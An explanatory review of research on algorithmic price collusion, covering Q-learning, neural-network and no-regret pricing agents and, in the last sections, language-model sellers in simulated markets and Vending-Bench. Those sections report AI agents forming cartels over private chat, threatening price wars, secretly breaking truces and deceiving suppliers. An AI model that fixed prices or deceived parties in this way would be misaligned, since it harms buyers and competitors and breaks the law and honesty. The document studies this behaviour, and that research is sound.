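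Sellers that learn to collude by trial and error do so without communicating. *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) warns that firms could therefore collude lawfully through their pricing software, perhaps without knowing it.

How serious this is depends partly on what keeps prices high. If a firm's pricing software overcharges because it has learned badly, a competitor can take the firm's customers, so the firm has a reason to replace the software. But if undercutting does lead to a loss, a firm that cares only about profit has no reason to change anything, and the high prices may last.

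Investigators can also test software in a way they can't test human managers. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a firm's pricing program and run it in a simulated copy of its market. Forcing a simulated rival to undercut the program would show how it responds, even if nobody at the firm had ever thought about the question.

### Sellers who take turns

Competing firms rarely change their prices at exactly the same moment. In Klein's simulation, two Q-learners take turns, so each price stays in force for two periods. Their products are identical, and production costs nothing. The cheaper seller gets the whole market, selling 1 − p units at price p, and sellers with equal prices split it. There are seven possible prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of one-sixth, and each seller responds only to its rival's current price, so its table has 49 entries instead of 3,375.

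The sellers' combined profit is highest when both charge 0.5, where each earns 0.125 per period. A seller that undercuts to 1/3 earns 0.222 until its rival's next turn. If the rival then cuts its price to 1/6, the first seller sells nothing until it can change its price again.

In 667 of 1,000 runs, each lasting 500,000 periods, the sellers reached what Klein defines as a collusive equilibrium, meaning that profits were above the competitive benchmark and neither seller could have gained by switching to another policy. In 241 of those runs, they earned the highest possible joint profit. When Klein repeated the forced undercut with these 241 pairs, prices spiralled down for a few periods and then jumped back to 0.5, and the undercutter lost money overall.

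When Klein allowed 25 prices instead of seven, almost no pair of sellers reached an equilibrium. The sellers undercut each other in small steps until one of them jumped back to a high price, and then the undercutting started again. The same seller always made the jump, and its rival earned more as a result. Average profits still exceeded the competitive benchmark, so buyers can face high average prices even when one seller could do better with a different policy.

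### More sellers, unequal costs and other changes

Calvano and colleagues also changed their own market in various ways, one at a time:

| Change to the market | Share of the monopoly's extra profit |
|---|---|
| None (two identical sellers) | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's unit cost falls from 1 to 0.5 | 76% |
| Demand varies at random, moderately | 80% |
| Demand varies at random, more strongly | 70% |
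| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

Economists expect less collusion when there are more sellers, because each has more to gain by undercutting the others. In early laboratory experiments with people, groups of two often colluded without communicating, groups of three rarely did, and groups of four or more almost never did, though some later experiments found more collusion in larger groups. The simulated sellers' profits fell more gradually as their number grew.

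Even that fall comes partly from the learning method. With three sellers, each table grows to about 50,000 entries, and with four, to more than 750,000, while the amount of exploration stays the same. When Calvano and colleagues gave three sellers more time to explore, their share rose from 64% to nearly 75%. The number of sellers therefore affects both the incentive to collude and the chance that the agents learn to do so.

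When sellers have unequal costs, they have to settle how to divide the gains as well as how high to set prices. To maximise their combined profit, the low-cost seller would have to expand and the high-cost one shrink, but the sellers cannot compensate each other. They settled on a division that favoured the high-cost seller. When one seller's cost was 0.25 and the other's was 1, the high-cost seller's profit was 44% higher than its rival's, relative to what each would have earned at Nash prices. Their combined profit fell, but they still captured 71% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn.

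Entry and exit disrupted collusion the most. Agents responded mildly to undercutting, and a sizeable fraction of undercuts were profitable. Real markets often combine entry, uneven costs and shifting demand. The experiments tested these one at a time, so they cannot show how much collusion would survive all of them together.

### Is the learning too slow to matter?

The sellers in the original experiment needed between 400,000 and several million periods to settle. The average for one typical setting was 850,000 periods, which would take 97 years at one price an hour.

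Den Boer and colleagues see this slow learning as a reason not to treat the result as a warning about real markets. The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learners reach collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's own objective. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, a profit 100 periods away is worth about 0.6% of the same profit today, and one 850,000 periods away is worth practically nothing. A firm with that objective would not accept a long stretch of random pricing for such distant gains.

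Raising the discount factor to suit short pricing periods doesn't solve the problem, because Q-learning works badly when the factor is very close to 1. The journal version adds that both firms would have to adopt the same algorithm at the same time, with the same settings and list of prices, even though a simple alternative performs better. It argues that such close coordination suggests the firms would need an explicit agreement.

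Calvano and colleagues had raised the issue of speed themselves and offered several partial answers. Profits start to rise long before the sellers' policies settle. In financial markets, where prices change much faster, millions of periods could pass within days, though their model does not describe such a market.

Firms could also train their software in a simulation before using it. To see how much that would help, Calvano and colleagues matched trained sellers with new partners. The share of the extra profit they captured fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what they had learned worked only with their old partner. As they continued to learn, they recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. That is still tens of thousands of periods, or more than a year of experimenting on real customers if the software sets one price an hour.

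The objection is a good reason to doubt that firms using basic Q-learning would soon start colluding. But Calvano and colleagues chose Q-learning for its simplicity, knowing that it learns slowly. They meant their experiment to show that collusion without communication is possible at all, and how fast it could happen depends on the algorithm.

### Faster algorithms

In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (current version October 2026), Kevin Frick tests a more advanced algorithm, soft actor-critic, in the same market. It uses one kind of neural network, the critic, to estimate how profitable each price would be, and another, the actor, to choose prices based on those estimates. The sellers can charge any price within the range instead of picking from a list of 15. Because learning carries over between similar prices, they need much less practice. They explore more where they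 are unsure and less where one price is clearly better.

These sellers could reach collusive pricing in about 50,000 periods, compared with roughly a million for Q-learning. At one price an hour, 50,000 periods is about six years. In German petrol retailing, by comparison, margins rose a couple of years after rival stations adopted pricing software, according to a study that Frick cites.

Only some runs produced collusion of this kind. Frick trained 100 pairs of sellers and forced each seller in turn to undercut its rival for one period. Undercutting was unprofitable in 36% of these tests (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). In those cases, the rival cut its price for one period, and both sellers then gradually raised theirs again. With three sellers, undercutting was unprofitable in 30% of tests.

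The 36% figure means little unless prices are also high, because undercutting was already unprofitable in 41% of the tests after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level. On average, the sellers captured about 30% of the monopoly's extra profit, far below the 85% in the original experiment and less than the 40% that sellers pricing completely at random would have captured. About one run in ten exceeded 50%. The experiment shows that much faster collusion is possible but far from typical, even in this simple market.

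The evidence is mixed on whether advanced pricing algorithms pose a greater risk of collusion than simple ones. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that many researchers have argued they will, if simple algorithms can learn to collude. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2024) compares table-based Q-learning with several neural-network methods. The Q-learners colluded in every type of market, whereas the neural-network sellers sometimes colluded and sometimes competed when demand followed the logit formula. When the sellers had limited production capacity, all the methods led to collusion.

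The choice of neural-network method also affects how much sellers collude. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) studies sellers with a limited stock to sell in each episode. Sellers trained with proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method, reached a collusion index of 0.43. Those trained with deep Q-learning, which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network, reached 0.23 after many more episodes.

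Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation in the standard market, and it was even faster. The sellers captured more than 80% of the monopoly's extra profit within about 5,000 periods, or seven months at one price an hour. But they had learned to charge high prices whatever their rival did, so undercutting did not start a price war. Their customers would pay as much as under collusion, but only until a competitor discovered that it could undercut the sellers without retaliation.

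## Are the high prices held up by threats or by incomplete learning?

Calvano and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the threat of a price war kept their sellers' prices high. Prices may instead have stayed high because the sellers never learned to undercut each other, even though doing so would have been profitable.

In economics, a punishment scheme is a rule for responding to departures from a path of prices so that departing is unprofitable. In James Friedman's classic version, sellers keep prices high until one of them departs from the path, then charge the Nash price forever. Dilip Abreu later generalised the idea to price wars that end, and that restart if a seller fails to take part. A rival's reaction to an undercut meets the definition only if it costs the undercutter more than any undercutting plan could gain.

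*Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) calls collusion genuine when sellers keep prices high because they expect retaliation, and spurious when they do so only because they are missing a chance to earn more.

### Disturbing the prices

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether threats or incomplete learning hold up the high prices in the standard experiment. They followed the frozen policies of their 1,024 pairs of Q-learners from all 225 possible starting points and calculated each pair's profits exactly.

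In one test, a seller was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period. In 960 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its own price, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51. Prices then climbed back, much as they do after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had found the same pattern earlier. This reaction is odd if its purpose is to deter undercutting, but it doesn't rule out a punishment scheme. Calvano and colleagues point out that Friedman's rule also punishes price rises, though they still find it puzzling that sellers would learn to punish them by trial and error.

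In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every starting point led to the same final prices or the same cycle of prices. In these pairs, prices would return to their old level after any disturbance, so their return after an undercut is weak evidence that the agents respond specifically to undercutting. Pairs of random, untrained tables also returned to their old prices 70% of the time. Training raised this to 99% and shortened the return from 14 periods to about 5.

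Calvano and colleagues noticed something similar in 2020, when 92% of their pairs of sellers returned to the same prices from any starting point. They took it as a sign that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation. The return itself fits either reading. Deterrence depends on how much the undercutter loses while prices are returning.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched each agent with a scripted rival that charges a high price until the agent undercuts it, then charges the Nash price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the agents had undercut this rival and started a permanent price war. But the agents had never met such a rival in training, so the test shows that their policies work badly against a new opponent, not whether the partners they trained with deterred them from undercutting.

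The researchers wrote two punishment rules by hand, one forgiving and one permanent, in tables of the same size. Both worked as intended, so the size of the tables was not the obstacle.

### Why one undercut loses money and a longer plan makes it

When one agent was forced to undercut its partner for one period, it lost money in 92% of the pairs. On average, it gained 0.035 at first and then lost 0.208 in discounted profit. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best response to each partner's frozen policy, it raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Both agents were already playing a best response in only one pair.

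These results are compatible because the forced undercut lasts only one period, after which the agent returns to its old policy and joins the price war, whereas an agent playing a best response can choose all the later prices too.

Suppose the two sellers in Rawat's market both charge 5 and earn 20 a day. One cuts its price to 4 and earns 21. The next day, both sellers' tables lead them to charge 3, so each earns 14, and on the third day both return to 5. The undercutter earns 55 over the three days (21 + 14 + 20), compared with 60 if it had kept its price at 5.

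Suppose the rival's table contains a bad entry that training hardly ever corrected: after a day on which the undercutter charged 4 and the rival charged 3, the rival charges 7. If the undercutter stays at 4 on the second day, it earns 15. On the third day it can charge 5 against the rival's 7 and earn 28. Its total over the three days is then 64, and if the rival returns to 5, the undercutter can repeat the sequence.

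Tables can easily contain such entries because of how the agents explore. As random pricing fades, both agents see the same few pairs of prices repeatedly and stop correcting the entries for other pairs. This loss of exploration makes prices settle, but it also stops the agents from discovering how to profit by charging different prices.

Calvano and colleagues reported much smaller errors in 2020. They found that about half of their pairs had reached an equilibrium, and that sellers lost only 0.2% on average by playing imperfectly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that this calculation changed one price at a time and assumed that the seller then went back to its old policy. But Calvano and colleagues describe their benchmark as a best response, so running both calculations on the same tables would settle the matter.

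The 2026 experiment also differed in its training, restarting the market every 10,000 periods and stopping after two million, even if the policies were still changing. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the best response gained 10.4%. Longer training seems to remove some of the weaknesses, but five pairs are too few to say how many.

A real competitor would struggle to find the best plan, because it would have to know how its rival responds to every pair of prices. The learned reactions probably protect high prices against crude undercutting. They offer less protection against a firm that can experiment at length or get hold of its rival's software.

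### The case for genuine collusion

The main evidence on the other side comes from changing how the sellers explore. Calvano and colleagues did this in a market with identical products, where each unit costs 1 and buyers pay up to 2. They compared the standard experiment's random exploration with optimistic initialization, in which every estimate in a seller's table starts far too high. When a seller tries a price, it earns less than estimated, so it moves on to another price and stops once its estimates match what it earns.

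Sellers without memory cannot collude, but they still settled on high prices with optimistic initialization. With random exploration, they almost always settled on about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Under random exploration, sellers with memory also priced competitively if they gave little weight to the future, but they earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit if they gave it enough weight.

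Under random exploration, prices rise only where collusion is possible in theory, which is hard to explain by bad learning alone. But sellers also need memory and patience to learn that a crude undercut loses money. The result is what we would expect if sellers had learned a partial deterrent, which discourages crude undercuts but could be defeated by a better plan.

The 2026 tests cover only table-based Q-learners with one demand formula and one discount factor. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) reports that sellers with neural networks also charge prices above the competitive level, even when they see little of their competitors' prices. High prices alone don't show what sustains them, but most of the 2026 tests would also work on these sellers.

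### New partners

Both sides agree that what each seller learns depends heavily on its partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso turned off learning and paired agents from different training runs, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell almost as far, to 0.138, when the agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, had already run this test with 20 possible prices, and their re-paired agents earned roughly the Nash profit. More time together didn't restore collusion while learning was off. Once learning was turned on, the agents regained a fairly high level of collusion, but only after a very long time. The researchers compare the failure with new partners to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data and does badly on new data. Two pairs could charge the same price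 but respond quite differently to an undercut.

Calvano and colleagues let their sellers keep learning after re-pairing them, which is why the sellers recovered most of what they had lost. Their test measures how quickly new partners can learn to coordinate. The frozen tests turn learning off, so they measure how well the policies sellers have already learned work with a new partner.

High prices held up by threats could still collapse when sellers are re-paired. Many different punishment schemes can support the same high price, and two sellers that learned different ones may each treat the other's normal behaviour as a departure and punish it. The collapse shows that the coordination is specific to the original pair, but not whether threats sustained it.

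Eschenbaum and colleagues found that prices could stay high after a change of partner if each agent saw only its own last price. This happened in some versions of the market, mainly those with higher costs. An agent that cannot see its rival's price cannot react to being undercut, so threats cannot explain these high prices.

### Longer lists of prices

If high prices depend on the sellers having practised together, giving them more prices to choose from should weaken coordination, because the same amount of practice has to cover more situations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this with two million periods of training each time:

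| Possible prices | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.23 |

The index fell as expected, but it stopped falling at about 0.23, which in this market is also the index of the best price against a rival that prices at random. With 200 prices, a table has eight million entries, so two million periods are too few to try each entry even once. The sellers may have learned little more than how to price against a random rival. That would also explain why, with 100 or 200 prices, almost every pair ended up at the same level.

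An index of 0.24 corresponds to about 37% of the monopoly's extra profit, well below the 70% that Calvano and colleagues' sellers captured with 100 prices. Those sellers kept learning until their policies settled, which may explain some of the difference.

### Errors that move together

Sellers can also keep prices high without being able to retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows how, using two memoryless Q-learners. Each has $2 and either invests it in a shared pool or keeps it. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the two split it equally. If g is 1.8, each ends up with $3.60 when both invest and $2 when neither does. When only one invests, it gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. Keeping the money earns an agent more whatever the other does, just as undercutting does in a single round of a pricing game.

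The learners still spend much of their time investing. While both invest, each occasionally tries keeping its money, does well, and raises its estimate for keeping. Eventually one of them switches, and the other soon follows because investing alone pays badly. Now both earn only $2, and their estimates for keeping fall quickly because they update them in almost every round. They rarely try investing, so their estimates for investing still reflect the rounds in which both invested. Investing soon looks better again, and both go back to it.

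The learners explore independently, but their errors are correlated because each one's payoff depends on what both do. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. For learners that start with the same estimates, a continuous-time approximation gives the exploration rate at which the cycle disappears:

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

At g = 1.8 the threshold exploration rate is 0.67, so the cycle can survive even if the learners explore, meaning they act at random, in half of all rounds. At g = 1.1 the threshold is about 0.095, so exploring in 10% of rounds is enough to stop the cycle. Below the threshold, the outcome also depends on the learners' starting estimates.

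Updating both estimates at the same speed removes the problem at any exploration rate. One way to do this is to tell each learner what the other action would have earned. A pricing program would need to know something about demand to work that out.

### Demand models that leave out the rival

Many firms use simpler software that estimates demand from past sales and then picks the most profitable price. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies what happens when these estimates leave out competitors' prices.

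In Rawat's market, a seller that charges p sells 10 − 2p + q units, where q is its rival's price. Suppose the two prices have always risen and fallen together. If the seller looks only at its own prices and sales, it will estimate demand as 10 − p, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias. It will then conclude that raising its price by 1 loses one sale instead of two, and maximise its estimated profit, (p − 1)(10 − p), by charging 5.5, which is also the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit.

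In Baek and colleagues' model, sellers begin by choosing random prices independently, so their prices are uncorrelated at first. But if they start in similar price ranges on the same side of the Nash price, their first estimates push both prices in the same direction. The resulting correlation makes demand look less sensitive to price, which keeps prices up and sustains the correlation. In the limit of very little initial variation and a very long horizon, sellers that start with the same average price below the Nash level end up at the monopoly price. Prices also quickly rose above the Nash level in simulations based on the Greater Boston rental market.

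Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, find that sellers who ignore their rivals converge to the Nash price if they keep varying their own prices enough. If the sellers experiment at first but then taper off, chance can lead them to competitive prices, nearly collusive ones or something in between.

Wu and Zeevi also show that a seller earns more by including competitors' prices in its model, whatever the others do. Once every seller does so, prices converge to the Nash level. When prices are high because sellers' models omit competitors' prices, each firm therefore has a reason to improve its software, provided it can observe those prices.

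Identical software can keep sellers just as ignorant. Baek and colleagues describe earlier work by Hansen and colleagues in which two copies of the same non-random algorithm soon began changing their prices together every time, so neither could learn what it would gain by undercutting the other.

### Learning without regret

Computer scientists have a way to measure missed opportunities. Regret is the average amount an algorithm would have gained per round by choosing the best single action every time. In Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, the formula over n rounds is

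regret = (1/n) × [ maxₐ Σᵢ uᵢ(a) − Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ) ]

Here uᵢ(a) is what action a would have earned in round i, and aᵢ is the action the algorithm took. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret approaches zero over time, whatever the other participants do.

If both sellers in Rawat's market charge 5 every day, each earns 20 a day. Against the same rival prices, a seller could have earned 21 by always charging 4, so its regret is 1 per day. Regret takes the rival's past prices as given, so it ignores any price war that an undercut would have started. Threats alone therefore cannot keep a no-regret seller charging a high price forever.

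*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that whether no-regret pricing is competitive depends on what the other seller does. In its simplest market, production costs nothing, buyers will pay up to 1, and the seller with the lower price gets every sale.

Suppose one seller randomly charges 0.48 half the time and 1 the other half, and never reacts to anything. A no-regret seller gradually learns its best fixed price against this. If it charges 0.47, it always sells and earns 0.47. If it charges 0.99, it sells only half the time but earns 0.495 on average, so it settles on 0.99. The other seller earns 0.24 on average, and buyers pay an average of 0.735. If the two had kept undercutting each other, both would have ended up earning almost nothing.

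The result holds for any no-regret algorithm, as long as the second seller earns at least what it would by pricing at random. Both sellers then share in the higher profits. With a stricter kind of no-regret algorithm, there is an equilibrium in which neither seller could gain by switching algorithms. Prices are then high without threats and without either seller missing an opportunity. The distinction between genuine and spurious collusion doesn't cover this case. But when both sellers use common no-regret methods in this market, prices converge to the competitive level.

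### Two routes in one trading market

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found both threats and faulty learning in the same simulated financial market. The speculators in this market have private information about what an asset is worth. A speculator that trades heavily on its information moves the price and reveals the information, so speculators can earn more if they all trade less heavily. The speculators are Q-learners in a repeated version of a standard trading model, as Yang (2025) explains in a discussion of the paper.

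The traders earned profits above the competitive level in two ways. One was a price-trigger strategy, in which traders hold back from trading aggressively and punish any departure they infer from a price movement. This happened when many other investors paid little attention to information and there was little noise trading (trading unrelated to the asset's value). Under other conditions, the profits came from a learning bias that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. In an earlier version of the paper, they called the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

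The role of noise makes sense, because traders can punish a departure only if they can detect it, and a departure is hard to distinguish from chance when random orders move the price a lot. The result suggests there may be no general answer to whether algorithms collude by threat or by mistake, since the same learning method did both.

### Replacing a rival or retraining an algorithm

The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if a new competitor replaced one of the sellers, or if one seller retrained its algorithm with plenty of experimentation:

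| What keeps prices high | A new rival arrives | One seller retrains |
|---|---|---|
| A complete punishment scheme | Prices hold only if the newcomer follows a compatible scheme | It finds no profitable way to undercut, so prices stay high |
| Habits specific to the pair | Prices fall, then recover slowly if both keep learning | It finds a profitable plan, and the old prices break down |
| Correlated errors | Prices can stay high if the newcomer learns in the same way and explores little | It learns to undercut, and the other seller follows |
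| Demand models that omit rivals | Prices fall if the newcomer models its rivals or keeps experimenting | Prices fall if it adds rivals' prices to its model |
| A no-regret seller facing a fixed strategy | Prices fall if a common no-regret method replaces the fixed strategy | The no-regret seller keeps its high price, which is already its best reply |

Replacing a rival hardly helps to distinguish a punishment scheme from habits the pair has learned, since prices can collapse either way. Retraining one seller against a frozen copy of its rival is more informative. The best-response calculation for the standard Q-learners is the ideal version of that test, and its gains of 10.4% and 17.5% suggest habits rather than a complete punishment scheme. The calculation doesn't predict where prices would go in a live market, because the rival would resume learning too.

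## Do language-model agents collude in the same way?

Collusion can appear within a few rounds when the sellers are language models. Their training text already covers price wars, cartels and competition law. They can also reason about a rival in words and, if the simulation includes a messaging system, write to it. Q-learning sellers start with no knowledge of markets and gain it only by setting prices many thousands of times.

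In most of these experiments, nobody trained the models on the simulation's profits, so the results show the models' existing dispositions. Further training can change those dispositions, as it did in Tran and Yu's small model.

### GPT-4 in the standard market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues used for Q-learners. Each run lasts 300 periods. In every period, a seller's prompt gives its goal, its unit cost, a price ceiling, and the last 100 periods of prices along with its own sales and profits. The prompt also includes the plans and insights that the model wrote in the previous period. It leaves out the demand formula and the fact that the rival is a computer program. The sellers can communicate only through their prices.

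The researchers compared two prompts, running each 21 times. Both made long-run profit the top priority. One added an instruction not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and the other added a statement that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales.

Both prompts led to prices above the Nash level. With the prompt that mentioned undercutting, prices averaged about 1.69 over the last 50 periods, which gives a collusion index of 0.48. The profit-focused prompt led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopoly's. In all 20 trials with each prompt, the models' output stated that a lower price sells more, so the wording seems to have changed their focus rather than given them new information.

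In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused prompt. The average price was 1.79, an index of 0.70, but the sellers captured only 43% of the monopoly's extra profit. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, they would have captured about 89%. Prices must therefore have varied considerably across runs or between the two sellers.

### Is it fear of a price war?

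Unlike Q-learners, the GPT-4 sellers wrote out their plans, which provide another kind of evidence. Of the 88,419 sentences in those plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of the finished runs. They replaced a seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its insights and had the model choose its price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. The insights were deleted in both cases, so the deletion alone cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. Both effects are small compared with the 0.925 gap between the monopoly price and cost, so fear of price wars probably explains only part of the high prices.

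The price wars may have been milder than the language models predicted. Fish and colleagues estimated how sellers responded to each other's previous prices. With the profit-focused prompt, a cut of 0.10 by one seller was followed by a cut of about 0.01 by the other in the next period. With the other prompt, the response was about 0.002.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and one permanently lowers its price to 1.60. At the first of these rates, and allowing for how each seller's price carries over from one period to the next, the rival's price would settle at about 1.74. The undercutter would then earn about 0.34 per period instead of 0.32. A typical Q-learner in the rival's position would have cut its price to about 1.54.

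Fish and colleagues interpret the responses as consistent with reward and punishment, but punishment this weak would leave undercutting profitable. But their estimate comes from ordinary price movements, and a sudden large cut might provoke a stronger reaction. Forcing one seller to undercut the other, as Calvano and colleagues did, would test this.

Two further results suggest that threats are not the main reason prices stay high. When the researchers gave each seller a different prompt, the one whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. They also told the models that early profit is always better than later profit, which should weaken any deterrent that depends on future losses. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, whereas impatient Q-learners priced much more competitively. But the instruction didn't say how much to discount later profit, so the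 comparison is loose.

### Sellers from different companies

Competing firms may well buy their pricing software from different suppliers. Lee tested this case with four sellers and the cheapest models from four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. All four models ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed.

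Lee tried 11 combinations, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each, and measured the results over the last 50 periods. The sellers could not send messages. With four sellers, the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. These are the results for eight of the combinations:

| Sellers | Average price | Share of the monopoly's extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
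| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

In most runs, the GPT sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that buyers left. Their negative figure therefore doesn't mean that they competed. Customers did slightly worse on average than they would have under a monopoly, and the sellers earned less than at Nash prices.

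The Gemini and Claude sellers ended with high prices largely because they started high and then stopped adjusting. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 in every run, and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices usually fell during the first 30 periods and then hardly moved. From then on, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18% of the time.

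Undercutting would often have raised a seller's profit. If three sellers charge the monopoly price, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by charging 1.50. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at 3.00, where each earned about 0.03. A seller that cut its price to 2.00 would have earned about 0.49 while the others stayed at 3.00. The sellers' notes nevertheless described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that nobody had a reason to leave. Prices in these runs stayed high because the sellers missed a profitable price cut, as the badly trained Q-learners did, though here the reason was that the models had stopped looking for a better price.

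Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets captured 31% of the monopoly's extra profit on average and uniform ones 40%, but the difference could be due to chance. Which models were selling mattered more. Markets with Gemini sellers tended to settle at higher prices, and two GPT sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling at all. The evidence for any single mixture is weak, because Lee tested seven and most of the differences aren't significant after correcting for the number of tests. It is strongest for the mixture with one seller of each kind. In *Institutional AI* (2026), an experiment on sellers that choose quantities, mixed pairs also colluded about as much as identical ones. Enforced rules reduced collusion in that experiment, but a written ban did not.

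The sellers that kept prices up gained less from it than their rivals. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The DeepSeek sellers captured 87% of the extra profit they would have made under a monopoly, while the Gemini sellers captured 59%. Economists call this pattern price leadership: one firm sets a high price and the others sell more by staying just below it. A competition authority that targeted the seller with the highest profits could therefore miss the one that led prices up.

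Lee expects the ranking of the models to go out of date quickly, and more capable models may behave differently. The more lasting result is that a market's behaviour can depend heavily on one or two of its sellers.

### When the sellers can talk

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

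When the agents had no direct way to communicate, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Competition also pushes sellers of the same product towards a single price, so matching alone is weak evidence of collusion. The test is how far the shared price stays above the wholesale cost.

Anthropic links the collusion to a broader pattern, in which agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choices. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents working on a computer game independently chose the same name for their copy of the code. This similarity can make it easier for agents to settle on a common price, but it can also destroy cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do so, the agents all betrayed at the same time and sharply reduced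 their rewards. In a test with limited bandwidth, agents making similar choices flooded a shared job queue.

*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* reports that models from every major developer repeatedly used an optional chat to form cartels in a simulated auction. One seller proposed that all sellers ask 63 in the next round and not undercut one another. The prompt told each agent that its only goal was to maximise its total profit and described it as a pure execution algorithm. That description may have discouraged the models from asking whether the agreement was legal.

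### A year of vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, gives them a longer and less restricted task in *Vending-Bench 2*. A model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models operate machines at the same location and can email one another. Customers almost always choose the cheapest product, so a seller gains a lot by undercutting the others.

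Some of the models formed cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices, though less often than earlier Claude models. After joining one agreement, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also often threatened a price war against sellers that did not keep to the agreed prices.

In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compared Opus 4.8 with Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In five Arena runs, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

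Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to propose a cartel. But even after allowing for the number of emails, Fable 5 wrote about coordination more than twice as often.

Agreements among the models often broke down. In a July game, the sellers bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. According to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026), the model cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed. If three sellers share the customers equally at $2.15, each earns 65 cents a bottle on a third of the sales. A seller that charges a cent less can earn 64 cents a bottle on nearly all the sales, almost three times as much in total.

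Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across the July runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). TechFeed adds that Opus 5 kept quiet for a week after abandoning one agreement with Kimi K3. During that week, Kimi K3 faced low prices from both competitors. Buyers are better off when a cartel breaks than when it holds, and the deception mainly hurt the other sellers.

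Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion between these more recent models in four Arena games, although all three deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games. Four games are too few to show that newer models have stopped forming cartels, but they do show that models can pursue profit successfully in the Arena without one.

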